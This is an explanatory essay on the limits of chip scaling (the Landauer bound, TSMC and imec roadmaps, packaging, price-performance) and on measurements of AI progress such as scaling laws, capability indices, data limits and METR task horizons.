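In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = k_B × T × ln 2

Here T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012.

According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, switching one logic gate in a real chip takes between 10^-16 and 10^-13 joules, which is roughly 35,000 to 35 million times the minimum. Chip makers cannot close all of this gap. A bit stored at the minimum energy would flip at random, so reliable operation needs perhaps 10 to 100 times more. Charging the wires also takes energy, and a useful calculation involves many gates. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock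 cycle, whereas a bare 16-bit multiplier might need about 4,800. Much of the rest handles control, data movement and other kinds of arithmetic.

Ho and colleagues therefore estimated a practical limit on energy efficiency. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires, gave each input a range of plausible values, and drew random combinations. Their central estimate is that conventional chips can become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100, though the true figure could easily be 40 or 1,000. Energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, chips would reach a 200-fold gain about 21 years after the H100's release, in the early 2040s.

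An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, while Ho and colleagues estimated that five years of electricity for it would cost about $3,000, so this energy limit is not yet what makes AI computing expensive. The limit would matter much more if chips became cheap and electricity did not. In principle, reversible circuits could use less energy than Landauer's minimum by never erasing information. Markov doubts that they will help in practice, because the working examples need temperatures near absolute zero and have not scaled up.

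### Epoch AI's plateau model

In 2022 the research group Epoch AI tried to turn the limit on transistor size into a date. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* uses data on 1,948 graphics processors (GPUs), the many-core chips on which most AI runs, released between 2006 and 2021. It measures their peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic, leaving out the special units for matrix calculations that AI relies on. Starting from 21 candidate features, the researchers found that two were enough to explain 95% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale):

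log10(FLOP per second) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log10(number of cores) − 0.40 × log10(process size in nanometres)

Doubling the number of cores multiplies speed by about 1.9. Halving the process size multiplies it by only 1.3, but smaller transistors also make room for more cores. Across the dataset, the number of cores doubled every 2.7 years and process size halved every 4.8 years.

The researchers extended the trends for the fastest chips until they reached two limits. Process size stops shrinking between 0.7 nanometres, a little more than the width of a silicon atom, and about 3 nanometres. After that, designers can add cores only by building each one from fewer transistors, which stops at between about 600,000 and a few million per core, near the lowest figures seen so far. In 1,000 simulated futures, the median dates for the two limits were 2030 and 2033, and speed levelled off between 2027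 and 2035 at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP per second. For example, the formula gives about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second for a chip with 80,000 cores and a process size of 1.5 nanometres.

Chips have already entered this range, but that doesn't show whether speeds will level off there. AMD rates its MI300X, released in 2023, at 1.6 × 10^14 operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic. But the MI300X combines several pieces of silicon, some of them stacked, and the model does not account for stacking. The forecast would clearly fail if a single conventional chip passed 10^15 operations per second, or if 32-bit speeds were still climbing steadily after 2035.

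The predicted ceiling is for 32-bit arithmetic, but AI developers mostly use arithmetic with fewer digits, and there chips have already reached that level. The H100 reaches 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, nearly 15 times its 32-bit rate and about equal to the top of the predicted range. Nvidia rates its next generation, Blackwell, at about 10^16 in 4-bit arithmetic. These speeds don't contradict the forecast, but they make a 32-bit plateau a poor guide to how much computing AI will have.

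Epoch AI also notes that the model has no explicit limit for heat, assumes that miniaturisation continues at its old pace until it suddenly stops, and leaves out both entirely different kinds of computer and designs that need fewer transistors per core than any so far. The same method predicts that the typical GPU will level off later than the fastest ones and at a higher speed. The researchers called this result counterintuitive and trusted it less.

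The choice of process size is a more serious weakness, because it is essentially the name of a manufacturing generation. Epoch AI defends the choice because process size used to track real dimensions closely, but the two are now diverging. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* describes plans by the Belgian research centre imec for generations with names well below Epoch AI's 0.7-nanometre floor. Gate pitch stays at 42 nanometres through several of them, and the extra density comes from stacking and other design changes. A future chip could therefore have a process size below the model's physical limit without its real dimensions passing that limit.

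### From ultimate bounds to working limits

The most general physical limits on computing are far beyond current hardware. In quantum mechanics, the maximum rate at which a system can change state is proportional to its energy. The physicist Seth Lloyd applied this limit to a computer that uses its entire mass as energy (E = mc²). For one kilogram, the maximum is about 5 × 10^50 operations per second, some 35 orders of magnitude beyond an H100. Closing that gap would take nearly 120 doublings, or about 240 years at one doubling every two years. Markov reports that Lloyd's bound would allow Moore's law to continue for 150 years, and a similar bound by Lawrence Krauss for 600. He considers both too loose to matter for practical computers.

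Engineers' estimates are much shorter, but they keep changing. According to Markov, the industry's consensus in 2014 was that Moore's law had 10 to 20 years left. The roadmap's IRDS (2016) white paper predicted that the basic dimensions of chips would stop shrinking around 2024. The 2022 edition, which Epoch AI quotes, gave a date of around 2028, four years later than the 2016 prediction.

Forecasters can calculate where a known technique stops working, but not which technique will replace it. That is why they were wrong about the limits of 193-nanometre light and the gate insulator. They were right about clock speed once voltages stopped falling, because no redesign has removed the 60-millivolt rule for ordinary transistors. Forecasts about gate pitch may prove partly right, with shrinking nearly over but density still rising as manufacturers build upwards.

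## Measurements of chips: slower shrinking and the technologies that made up for it

Transistors are still shrinking, but much more slowly than Moore's law requires. A dollar spent on AI chips still buys more computation every year, because designers have found other ways to improve them. Measurements of both trends are now good enough to estimate roughly how much of the growth in AI training comes from better chips and how much from bigger budgets.

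### Density by generation

The most useful record of shrinking comes from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading AI chips. TSMC names its chip generations after nominal sizes, so N3 stands for 3 nanometres and A14 for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nanometres. It reports some density gains for logic (the circuits that calculate) and others for a mixed chip. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) gives the mix as 50% logic, 30% SRAM (the fast memory built into a processor) and 20% analogue circuits.

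| Generation | Compared with | Volume production | Density multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | N7 | 2020 | 1.8 (logic) |
| N3 and N3E | N5 | 2022–2023 | 1.6–1.7 (logic) |
| N2 | N3E | Late 2025 | Over 1.15 (mixed chip) |
| A16 | N2P, a faster N2 | 2027 | 1.07–1.10 (mixed chip) |
| N2U | N2P | 2028 | 1.02–1.03 (logic) |
| A14 | N2 | 2028 | 1.23 (logic), 1.2 (mixed chip) |
| A13 | A14 | 2029 | 1.06 (6% less area) |

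The figure for N5 comes from SemiAnalysis' *Apple’s A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²*, and the one for N3 from WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022*. The gain for N2 comes from a conference paper summarized in TSMC's *Logic*. According to SemiWiki, the comparison appears to be with N3E, the less dense version of the 3-nanometre generation, so the gain over the original N3 would be smaller.

TSMC (2025) promised "more than 20%" higher logic density for its A14 process than for N2, with A14 production in 2028, about three years after N2. A 20% gain every three years would double density in about 11 years, and the more exact logic figure of 23% would double it in 10. If density doubled every two years, it would rise 2.8-fold in three years.

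A13 hardly changes the result. TSMC (2026) describes it as a direct shrink of A14 that saves 6% of the area. Together, the steps from N2 to A14 and from A14 to A13 make logic 1.3 times as dense in four years, a rate that again doubles density in a little over ten years. The slowdown began before A14, since the step from N3E to N2 took about two years and increased density by about 15%.

These plans are fairly reliable as forecasts of density, because the work is already far along. TrendForce's *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target* (2026) reports that C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, now puts the time from development to high-volume production at five to seven years. Dates can still move, as with A16, which TSMC now expects to produce in volume in 2027 instead of 2026. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, attributes that timing to customers, however, and says the process will be ready in 2026.

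### The stall in SRAM

A standard SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. The smallest cell in TSMC's N5 process covered 0.021 square micrometres. WikiChip Fuse reported from TSMC's conference papers that the first version of N3 made the cell 5% smaller, while N3E left it the same size as in N5. The N2 cell also covers 0.021 square micrometres, according to the paper summarized in TSMC's *Memory*, but engineers fitted 1.1 times as much memory into each square millimetre by adapting the design and the manufacturing process to each other. Before that paper appeared, Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gave about 0.0175 for the N2 cell, but TSMC's own figure is more reliable.

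Memory that does not shrink takes up a growing share of the chip. WikiChip Fuse worked this out for an imaginary chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM:

| Generation | Whole chip | SRAM | SRAM's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| N16 | 255 mm² | 45 mm² | 18% |
| N5 | 56 mm² | 12.6 mm² | 22% |
| N3 | 44 mm² | 12.6 mm² | Nearly 30% |

Real products show the same effect. Apple's phone processor of 2020 (also named A14) packed 11.8 billion transistors into 88 square millimetres. It was 1.49 times as dense as its predecessor, while TSMC had advertised 1.8 times for N5. SemiAnalysis attributes the shortfall to the slow progress of SRAM. Some AI start-ups design chips that are largely SRAM, so the stall affects them sooner than others. Intel was still shrinking its SRAM cells in 2022, but each generation reduced them to 70% or 80% of their previous size, compared with the 50% or 60% that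 had been normal.

In the autumn of 2026 the trade press reported that A14 would shrink the cell by about 19%. The percentage compares a reported target of less than 0.017 square micrometres with 0.021 for N2 (Design & Reuse, *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028*). 권 (2026), in *TSMC, 1.4나노 개발 공개·삼성은 2나노 고도화⋯AI칩 수주 경쟁*, found the target in the abstract that TSMC submitted to the December 2026 meeting of IEDM, the main conference on transistor technology.

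The target also fits TSMC's other figures for A14. Consider a chip whose area is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits. If logic becomes 1.23 times as dense, SRAM becomes 1.24 times as dense and the analogue circuits do not shrink, the chip needs 0.5/1.23 + 0.3/1.24 + 0.2 = 0.85 of its old area. Its density therefore rises by a factor of 1.18, close to the announced 1.2. SRAM is thus shrinking again after a long pause. With a 19% reduction in area between 2020 and 2028, its density would take about 26 years to double at the same rate.

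### Cost per transistor

Transistors get cheaper only while density rises faster than the price of a wafer. James reports in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* that at 3 nanometres TSMC had to print some layers in several exposures of extreme ultraviolet light, which raised its costs. For N3E, a later version of the process, TSMC went back to single exposures on some layers and gave up part of the density gain. Patel and Ahmad (2022) concluded that shrinking had begun to raise costs and that Moore's law was "dead in economic terms".

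TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, but its density figures imply that they can rise by about 15% from N3E to N2, 20% from N2 to A14 and 6% from A14 to A13 before transistors become more expensive. The 20% limit works out to a little over 6% a year. If wafer prices still rise by 10% a year, as Chris Mack found they did in the decade to 2015, each transistor will cost 3% or 4% more every year until 2028. That price trend is uncertain, but even a fairly slow rise would now cancel the gain from shrinking.

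TSMC has adapted its plans to customers who respond differently to cost. Makers of phones and other consumer devices will get a new generation every year. Often it will be a small step, such as A13, that lets them reuse their designs. Makers of AI chips will get a new generation every two years, A16 and then A12, with larger gains at a higher price. TSMC is also delaying its use of the newest lithography machines, which have a larger lens aperture, until after 2029. Zhang called them "very, very expensive". Intel plans to start using them in 2027 or 2028.

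### Roadmaps to 2041

The most detailed public plan for the years after 2029 comes from imec. Designers build logic from standard cells, small blocks whose width depends on the gate pitch, so multiplying the gate pitch by the cell height gives a rough measure of area. The dimensions below come from Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) and TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026).

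| Generation | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

The estimate for A14 agrees with TSMC's. From A14 to A3, density would double about every seven years, which is faster than today but far slower than Moore's law. Most of the gain would come from reducing the height of the cells, for which imec relies on a new kind of transistor.

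Logic circuits use transistors in complementary pairs, in which one conducts when the gate voltage is high and the other when it is low. In current chips the two stand side by side. In a complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), one sits on top of the other, so the cell no longer needs a gap between them. Intel has reported that this could shrink logic by 30% to 50%. Imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* predicts that CFETs will enter production with the A7 generation, in the early 2030s.

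CFETs work in small laboratory circuits. TSMC has built a test circuit with about 1,000 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. At a conference in 2026, Intel presented simple CFET switching circuits with a gate pitch of 45 nanometres, the pitch that imec expects of A14, according to VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026). Manufacturers are reluctant to invest heavily in equipment for a new design unless they can use the design for several generations, so imec simulated a CFET circuit at the dimensions of A7, A5 and A3. Smaller cells leave room only for narrower transistors, which carry less current, so each generation needed further changes to maintain speed. By A3, these included silicon crystals with different orientations for the two types of transistor.

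Imec has already pushed back dates in its roadmap. In February 2023 it expected the A2 generation by 2036, but in the 2026 version it expects A2 around 2041.

The IRDS, the chip industry's joint roadmap, has slipped differently, postponing the end of shrinking from about 2024 to about 2028. Slower shrinking could explain both the later A2 and this later end, which might otherwise sound like good news. An industry that takes smaller steps needs longer to reach the same limit. The two roadmaps also end at nearly the same gate pitch, 38 nanometres in the IRDS and 39 in imec's.

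### What took over from shrinking

Nvidia's most recent chips owe little of their added speed to smaller transistors. The H100, from 2022, and its successor Blackwell, from 2024, both use versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre technology. An H100 has 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon, and a Blackwell processor has 208 billion on two. Blackwell's rated speed in 4-bit arithmetic is ten times the H100's in 16-bit arithmetic. Halving the length of the numbers twice accounts for a factor of about four, and the remaining factor of about 2.5 is close to the ratio of the transistor counts.

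**Matrix units.** Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying grids of numbers (matrices). Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications but only 2n² input numbers, so the hardware can use each number n times. Much of an ordinary processor core's work is fetching numbers and instructions. A matrix unit loads a block of numbers once and shares them among many multipliers. With 4 × 4 blocks, for example, 32 inputs feed 64 multiplications. The H100 does 16-bit arithmetic nearly 15 times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic. Shorter numbers account for a factor of two, and matrix units for the remaining factor of about seven. Designers can still enlarge matrix units, but the gain from introducing them happens only once.

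**Lower precision**, which means using fewer bits for each number, makes chips faster. The circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, and shorter numbers also take up less memory and move faster between chips. Epoch AI, which keeps data on more than 180 AI chips, describes a steady move to shorter formats as manufacturers built hardware for them. Halving the length usually doubles the rated speed, so going from 32 bits to 4 makes it about eight times higher. Most of the possible gain has already been made, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and two more halvings would reduce it to a single bit. Parts of training also need longer numbers.

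**Chiplets and packaging.** A lithography machine can print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, which is called the reticle limit. To build a larger processor, manufacturers make several smaller pieces (chiplets) and join them on a base with very fine wiring. In 2026 TSMC was producing packages of 5.5 times the reticle limit. It plans to reach 14 times in 2028, with about ten large computing chips and 20 stacks of memory. At that rate, package area would double about every year and a half, faster than Moore's law.

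A bigger package brings more computing power together, which speeds up communication between the pieces, but the customer has to pay for more silicon. The saving per transistor comes mainly from yield. If defects fall at random with density D, a chip of area A has none with probability e^(−A × D). With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of 8-square-centimetre chips work, but 82% of 2-square-centimetre chips do. Manufacturers who test small chips before joining them can therefore get up to 1.8 times as much working silicon from a wafer. The advantage is smaller in practice, because they can also salvage large chips by switching off the faulty parts. Chiplets also help with the SRAM stall, because memory that hardly shrinks can stay on an older, cheaper generation while the logic moves to the newest one.

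Packages cannot keep growing for long. TSMC is developing a system 40 times the size of the reticle limit, which would cover about half the area of a standard wafer. In 2025 TSMC scheduled it for 2027, but a year later it postponed it to 2029.

**Stacking and memory.** Memory chips deliver data more slowly than processors can use it, a problem that imec calls the memory wall. High-bandwidth memory stacks several memory chips and places the stack beside the processor, where thousands of short connections can run in parallel. Manufacturers can stack logic chips in the same way. IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026) reports that TSMC's A14 process will support stacked chips with connections 4.5 micrometres apart, or about 49,000 per square millimetre.

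Flash memory, used in phones and solid-state drives, has been built in a growing number of layers for years and gives an idea of the economics of stacking. *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026) describes how SK Hynix went from 238 layers to 321. Each wafer held 44% more memory but needed 30% more processing steps, so memory per step rose by only about a tenth. Manufacturers can add layers repeatedly, but most of the extra capacity requires extra processing. Heat is a further obstacle to stacking logic chips.

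**Links and power.** Large AI systems connect thousands of chips, which often wait for data from each other. TSMC planned to start producing optical links in 2026 that sit inside the chip package instead of on the circuit board, which doubles their power efficiency and cuts the delay to a tenth. Another change moves the power wires to the back of the chip, leaving more room for signals on the front. Chips made with TSMC's A16 process, which uses this design, run 8% to 10% faster than those made with its N2P process, or use 15% to 20% less power. 권 reports a similar result from Samsung, 8% more speed or 15% less power. Manufacturers can refine both technologies, but most of the benefit comes when they first adopt them.

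**Liquid cooling.** A litre of water can carry away more than 3,000 times as much heat as a litre of air for the same rise in temperature, so operators can run liquid-cooled chips at higher power and pack them closer together. The benefit is hard to measure separately because it shows up in the other improvements, such as bigger packages and shorter links.

**Software.** A chip reaches its rated speed only when the data arrive on time. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, better software can speed it up by at most a factor of 2.5. Each new chip design brings a new gap between rated and achieved speed, so programmers can make such gains repeatedly, but they are mostly recovering speed that the hardware already offered. Algorithms that need fewer operations for the same result are a separate source of progress.

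Most of these technologies give one large gain and then small ones, so the trend stays steady only if designers keep finding new ideas, as they have for two decades. Unlike the shrinking of transistors, these technologies follow no simple rule that predicts the next step. Stacking and faster links have the most room left to improve. Imec aims to make memory built into the base beneath the processor 7.5 times as dense between N2 and A2, and to raise the data rate per square millimetre 200-fold from A14 to A2, but the dates on its roadmap have already slipped.

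### Chips or budgets

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, measures the combined effect on price-performance. Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. The 2023 essay on AI winters estimated a doubling time of 2.1 years for an earlier period. The methods may differ, but there is no sign that price-performance slowed along with transistor density.

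Progress behind the 49% figure was uneven. Price-performance was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, so the trend could look very different after the next new product. The figure also depends on Nvidia's pricing, not just its engineering. A manufacturer can keep part of the improvement as profit when demand exceeds supply, but might have to pass more of it on to buyers in a slump.

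Over a longer period, since 2020, the training compute of the largest language models has grown fivefold each year. If the current rate of price-performance applies, better chips contribute a factor of 1.49, and the remaining factor is 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4. Growth rates multiply, so the fair way to divide them is by their logarithms:

log 1.49 ÷ log 5 = 0.17 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.25

Better chips therefore account for about a quarter of the growth. The rest comes from spending on more chips and on running them longer. Epoch AI separately estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, so the figures are consistent even though they cover different periods.

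The same method shows what would remain if one source of growth stopped:

| Case | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 5× | 1.4 years | About 3,100× |
| Chips stop improving | 3.4× | 1.9 years | About 430× |
| Budgets stay level | 1.5× | 5.8 years | About 7× |
| Budgets stay level and chips improve only by TSMC's shrinking | 1.06× | 38 years | 1.4× |

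The last case leaves almost no growth, even though it assumes that wafer prices stay constant. Moore's law in the narrow sense of smaller transistors now contributes very little to the growth of AI training compute. That weakens the first step of the pessimists' argument, because this growth would barely slow if shrinking stopped altogether. But three quarters of the growth depends on money, so a loss of investor confidence would slow it far more than any problem in chip manufacturing.

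A one-time cut in budgets is easier to recover from than a long freeze. If spending on training fell by half, which is the 2023 essay's threshold for a winter, better chips would make up for the loss in 1.7 years at the present rate of improvement. This assumes that chips would keep improving through the slump, although chip developers depend on the same customers who would be cutting their spending.

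Better chips account for more of the growth in computing power across the AI industry than in the largest training runs. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the training compute of the largest models. By the same calculation, better chips account for just over two fifths of this industry-wide growth. The largest training runs have therefore been taking a rising share of the world's new computing power, which cannot go on indefinitely.

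### Whether Moore's law is dead

People who declare Moore's law dead usually mean density or cost. Patel and Ahmad's 2022 verdict concerns the cost of transistors, the quantity Moore began with in 1965. Wong and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that gains in density, power consumption and cost had "slowed to a crawl", and suggested the name "Moore's Wall". They added that the chip industry has a long history of proving its doubters wrong. TSMC's figures support the pessimists on density, which now takes 10 or 11 years to double. The pessimists are probably right about cost too, but outsiders cannot prove it without wafer prices.

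TSMC maintains that Moore's law is alive, if slower. 3DTested's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14* describes a slide TSMC used to make this case. The slide measures efficiency, which is not part of Moore's law, and a 4.2-fold gain in ten years is a doubling every 4.8 years. In 2023, imec researchers admitted that shrinking by lithography alone was slowing, but they expected new transistors, stacking and specialized designs to continue the law.

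The optimists have a better case if they count transistors per package. That number rose 2.6-fold in the two years from the H100 to Blackwell, slightly faster than the doubling Moore's law predicts, and TSMC's plans for larger packages would sustain that pace until 2028. But Blackwell joins two chips, which is not the same as making transistors smaller or cheaper. This distinction matters little to AI developers as long as price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, but that now depends much more on packaging, number formats and Nvidia's pricing than on transistor size.

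## Measurements of AI systems: has progress slowed?

Developers can still buy more computing power every year, but the second step in the pessimists' argument is that each extra unit improves models less, so capabilities could stall even if chips kept getting cheaper. Pessimists also argue that developers will run out of text to train on, and that models do poorly on unfamiliar or long tasks. On most measures AI has improved faster since 2024 than it did before, though the evidence that it can do whole jobs is much weaker.

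### Diminishing returns

A scaling law for a language model usually has this form:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next word of a text, and C is its training compute. A and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict every next word. The other term, A × C^(−α), is the reducible error.

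Suppose that the exponent α is 0.05, close to early estimates for language models. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible error by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) = 0.89. Halving the reducible error takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, and at that rate it takes between eight and nine years to halve the error. The pessimists are therefore right that scale has diminishing returns.

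But a smooth error curve doesn't show what a model can do. Most words in a text are either easy or impossible to guess, so the average error barely falls when a model learns something difficult and rarely needed, such as how to complete a proof. Small gains in accuracy per step also compound over long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the example of an AI agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and completes only 36% of twenty-step tasks. If it got 99% of steps right, it would complete 82% of them.

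Researchers therefore test abilities directly. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. A statistical model estimates how difficult each benchmark is and gives every AI model a single score. These are some of the models that set a record on release:

| Model | Released | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
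| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 |

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering, first appeared in September 2024. Since then the record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. The trend Epoch AI fitted to models released up to June 2026 implies a record of about 168 by mid-November. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of 11 November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, at the very top of the forecast's 90% range.

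Part of that excess probably comes from a change of method. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, but the November newsletter gave it 169. Epoch AI switched the index to a different statistical model between the two publications. Progress was also less steady than the trend line. No model released between mid-June and the end of August 2026 beat the record of 162, which by then was about three points behind the trend.

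### Doing more with the same computation

A scaling law describes one way of training a model, and developers keep finding methods that need less computation to reach the same performance. In 2019 a network could match AlexNet, the image-recognition system of 2012, with 97.7% less training compute, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). This was a gain in algorithmic efficiency of more than 40-fold in seven years. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, proposed treating gains of only about twofold in five years as a sign of a slowdown.

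*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates the efficiency of language models from how fast the price of reaching a fixed test score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. The tests included GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and AIME, a mathematics test. To separate better algorithms from shrinking profit margins, the study used open-weight models, which anyone may run, so competition should keep prices close to costs. After removing the effect of cheaper chips, it found that the cost still fell about threefold a year, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA Diamond. Even the low end, 1.5-fold a year, comes to more than sevenfold in five years, far above the 2020 paper's threshold.

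The estimate depends on which models it includes. Gundlach and colleagues included only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier models. Across all open models, efficiency on GPQA Diamond did not measurably improve, perhaps because many developers were optimising for something else, such as speed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that estimates based on training agree fairly well with the threefold figure.

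If training has also become three times as efficient each year, fivefold growth in compute has the effect of 15-fold growth. With an exponent of 0.05, reducible error then falls by about 13% a year instead of 8%, and halves in about five years instead of nearly nine. Returns still diminish, but developers have been increasing their inputs fast enough to make up for it. How long they can keep doing this depends on money, power and chips.

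### Running out of human text

Language models first learn from human writing, and the supply is finite. In 2022 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. They revised this estimate in 2024, partly because carefully filtered web pages had proved more useful than expected and because a model can learn from the same text several times. They put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and projected that the largest training runs would need all of it between 2026 and 2032.

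A rough calculation gives a similar date. Meta trained Llama 3.1, one of the largest open models of 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. Developers commonly enlarge a model and its training data in equal proportion, so the data grow with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, the data grow about 2.2-fold and reach 300 trillion tokens around 2028. A shortage of text would therefore only be starting to have an effect now, so continued progress up to 2026 does not rule it out.

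Developers can work around a shortage of training data in three ways. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires problems and a way to check the answers, but no human solutions. The second is synthetic data, which is text that AI models write and developers filter, although mistakes the filter misses can end up in the next model. The third is to use more computation when the model answers, by letting it reason for longer.

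Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI progress around the time reasoning models appeared and found one on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML, a coding benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Progress there may not have sped up because reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such conditions, which would fit the suspicion that the new methods work best on the kinds of problem developers train on. But WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to reveal a modest change. Reasoning models cannot be the whole explanation for the acceleration, because an earlier Epoch AI summary dates the change in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models.

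Models have also improved without writing longer answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested GPT-6 Astra without letting it write out any reasoning. Astra succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people somewhere between 15 and 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. However, Astra may still be doing extra computation that doesn't appear in its answers. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, calls it "lightly looped", which suggests that it runs data through some of its layers more than once. Astra also gained most on puzzles that require many consecutive steps.

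### Unfamiliar problems

Some sceptics think that models mostly recombine what they have seen, and so will stall on problems that don't resemble their training data. A demanding test of this is Tier 4, the top level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, which consists of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. In September 2026, Latent Space reported a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

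In the autumn of 2026 AI solved open problems whose answers, unlike those to a benchmark, could not have leaked into training data, because nobody knew them. On 6 October, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which optimization problems are hard even to approximate. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and had guided the approach at first. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day.

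These proofs are strong evidence that models can go beyond their training examples. They are weaker evidence about other subjects, because a computer can often check a mathematical result, which gives reinforcement learning an unusual advantage in mathematics. Progress is uneven even within computing. Lee found that Astra led on mathematics but scored below Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

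Tests in unfamiliar environments give a more mixed picture. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in puzzle worlds whose rules it has to discover. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9%, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the ARC Prize organisation, which runs the test, as measuring 63% with one set-up and 99% with a new adapter between model and test. The higher score therefore reflects both the model and the software around it. In July 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a benchmark based on a complex board game, on which models struggled to learn from earlier attempts. New versions do improve at games, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. But an employee needs to learn on the job, which improvement between versions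 does not show.

### Longer tasks and reliability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be before a model is more likely to fail than to succeed. It pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to their success rate. With h as the 50% time horizon, the curve has the form:

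P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, not to how long an agent can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed.

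| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Metavert, which took these figures from METR's data, gives a doubling time of about 129 days for the 50% horizon, or roughly a sevenfold increase each year. The gap between the two horizons partly supports William Eden's argument that even 99% accuracy is too low for much of the economy. For Mythos Preview, the two values imply a curve with a slope, β, of about 0.8. If the same curve held at 99% reliability, the horizon would be only about three minutes. This is an extrapolation, since METR does not publish a 99% figure because it would need many more tasks, but the tasks a model can do reliably are clearly much shorter than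 those it can do half the time. The 80% horizon has also been growing, and METR sees very similar trends at both levels.

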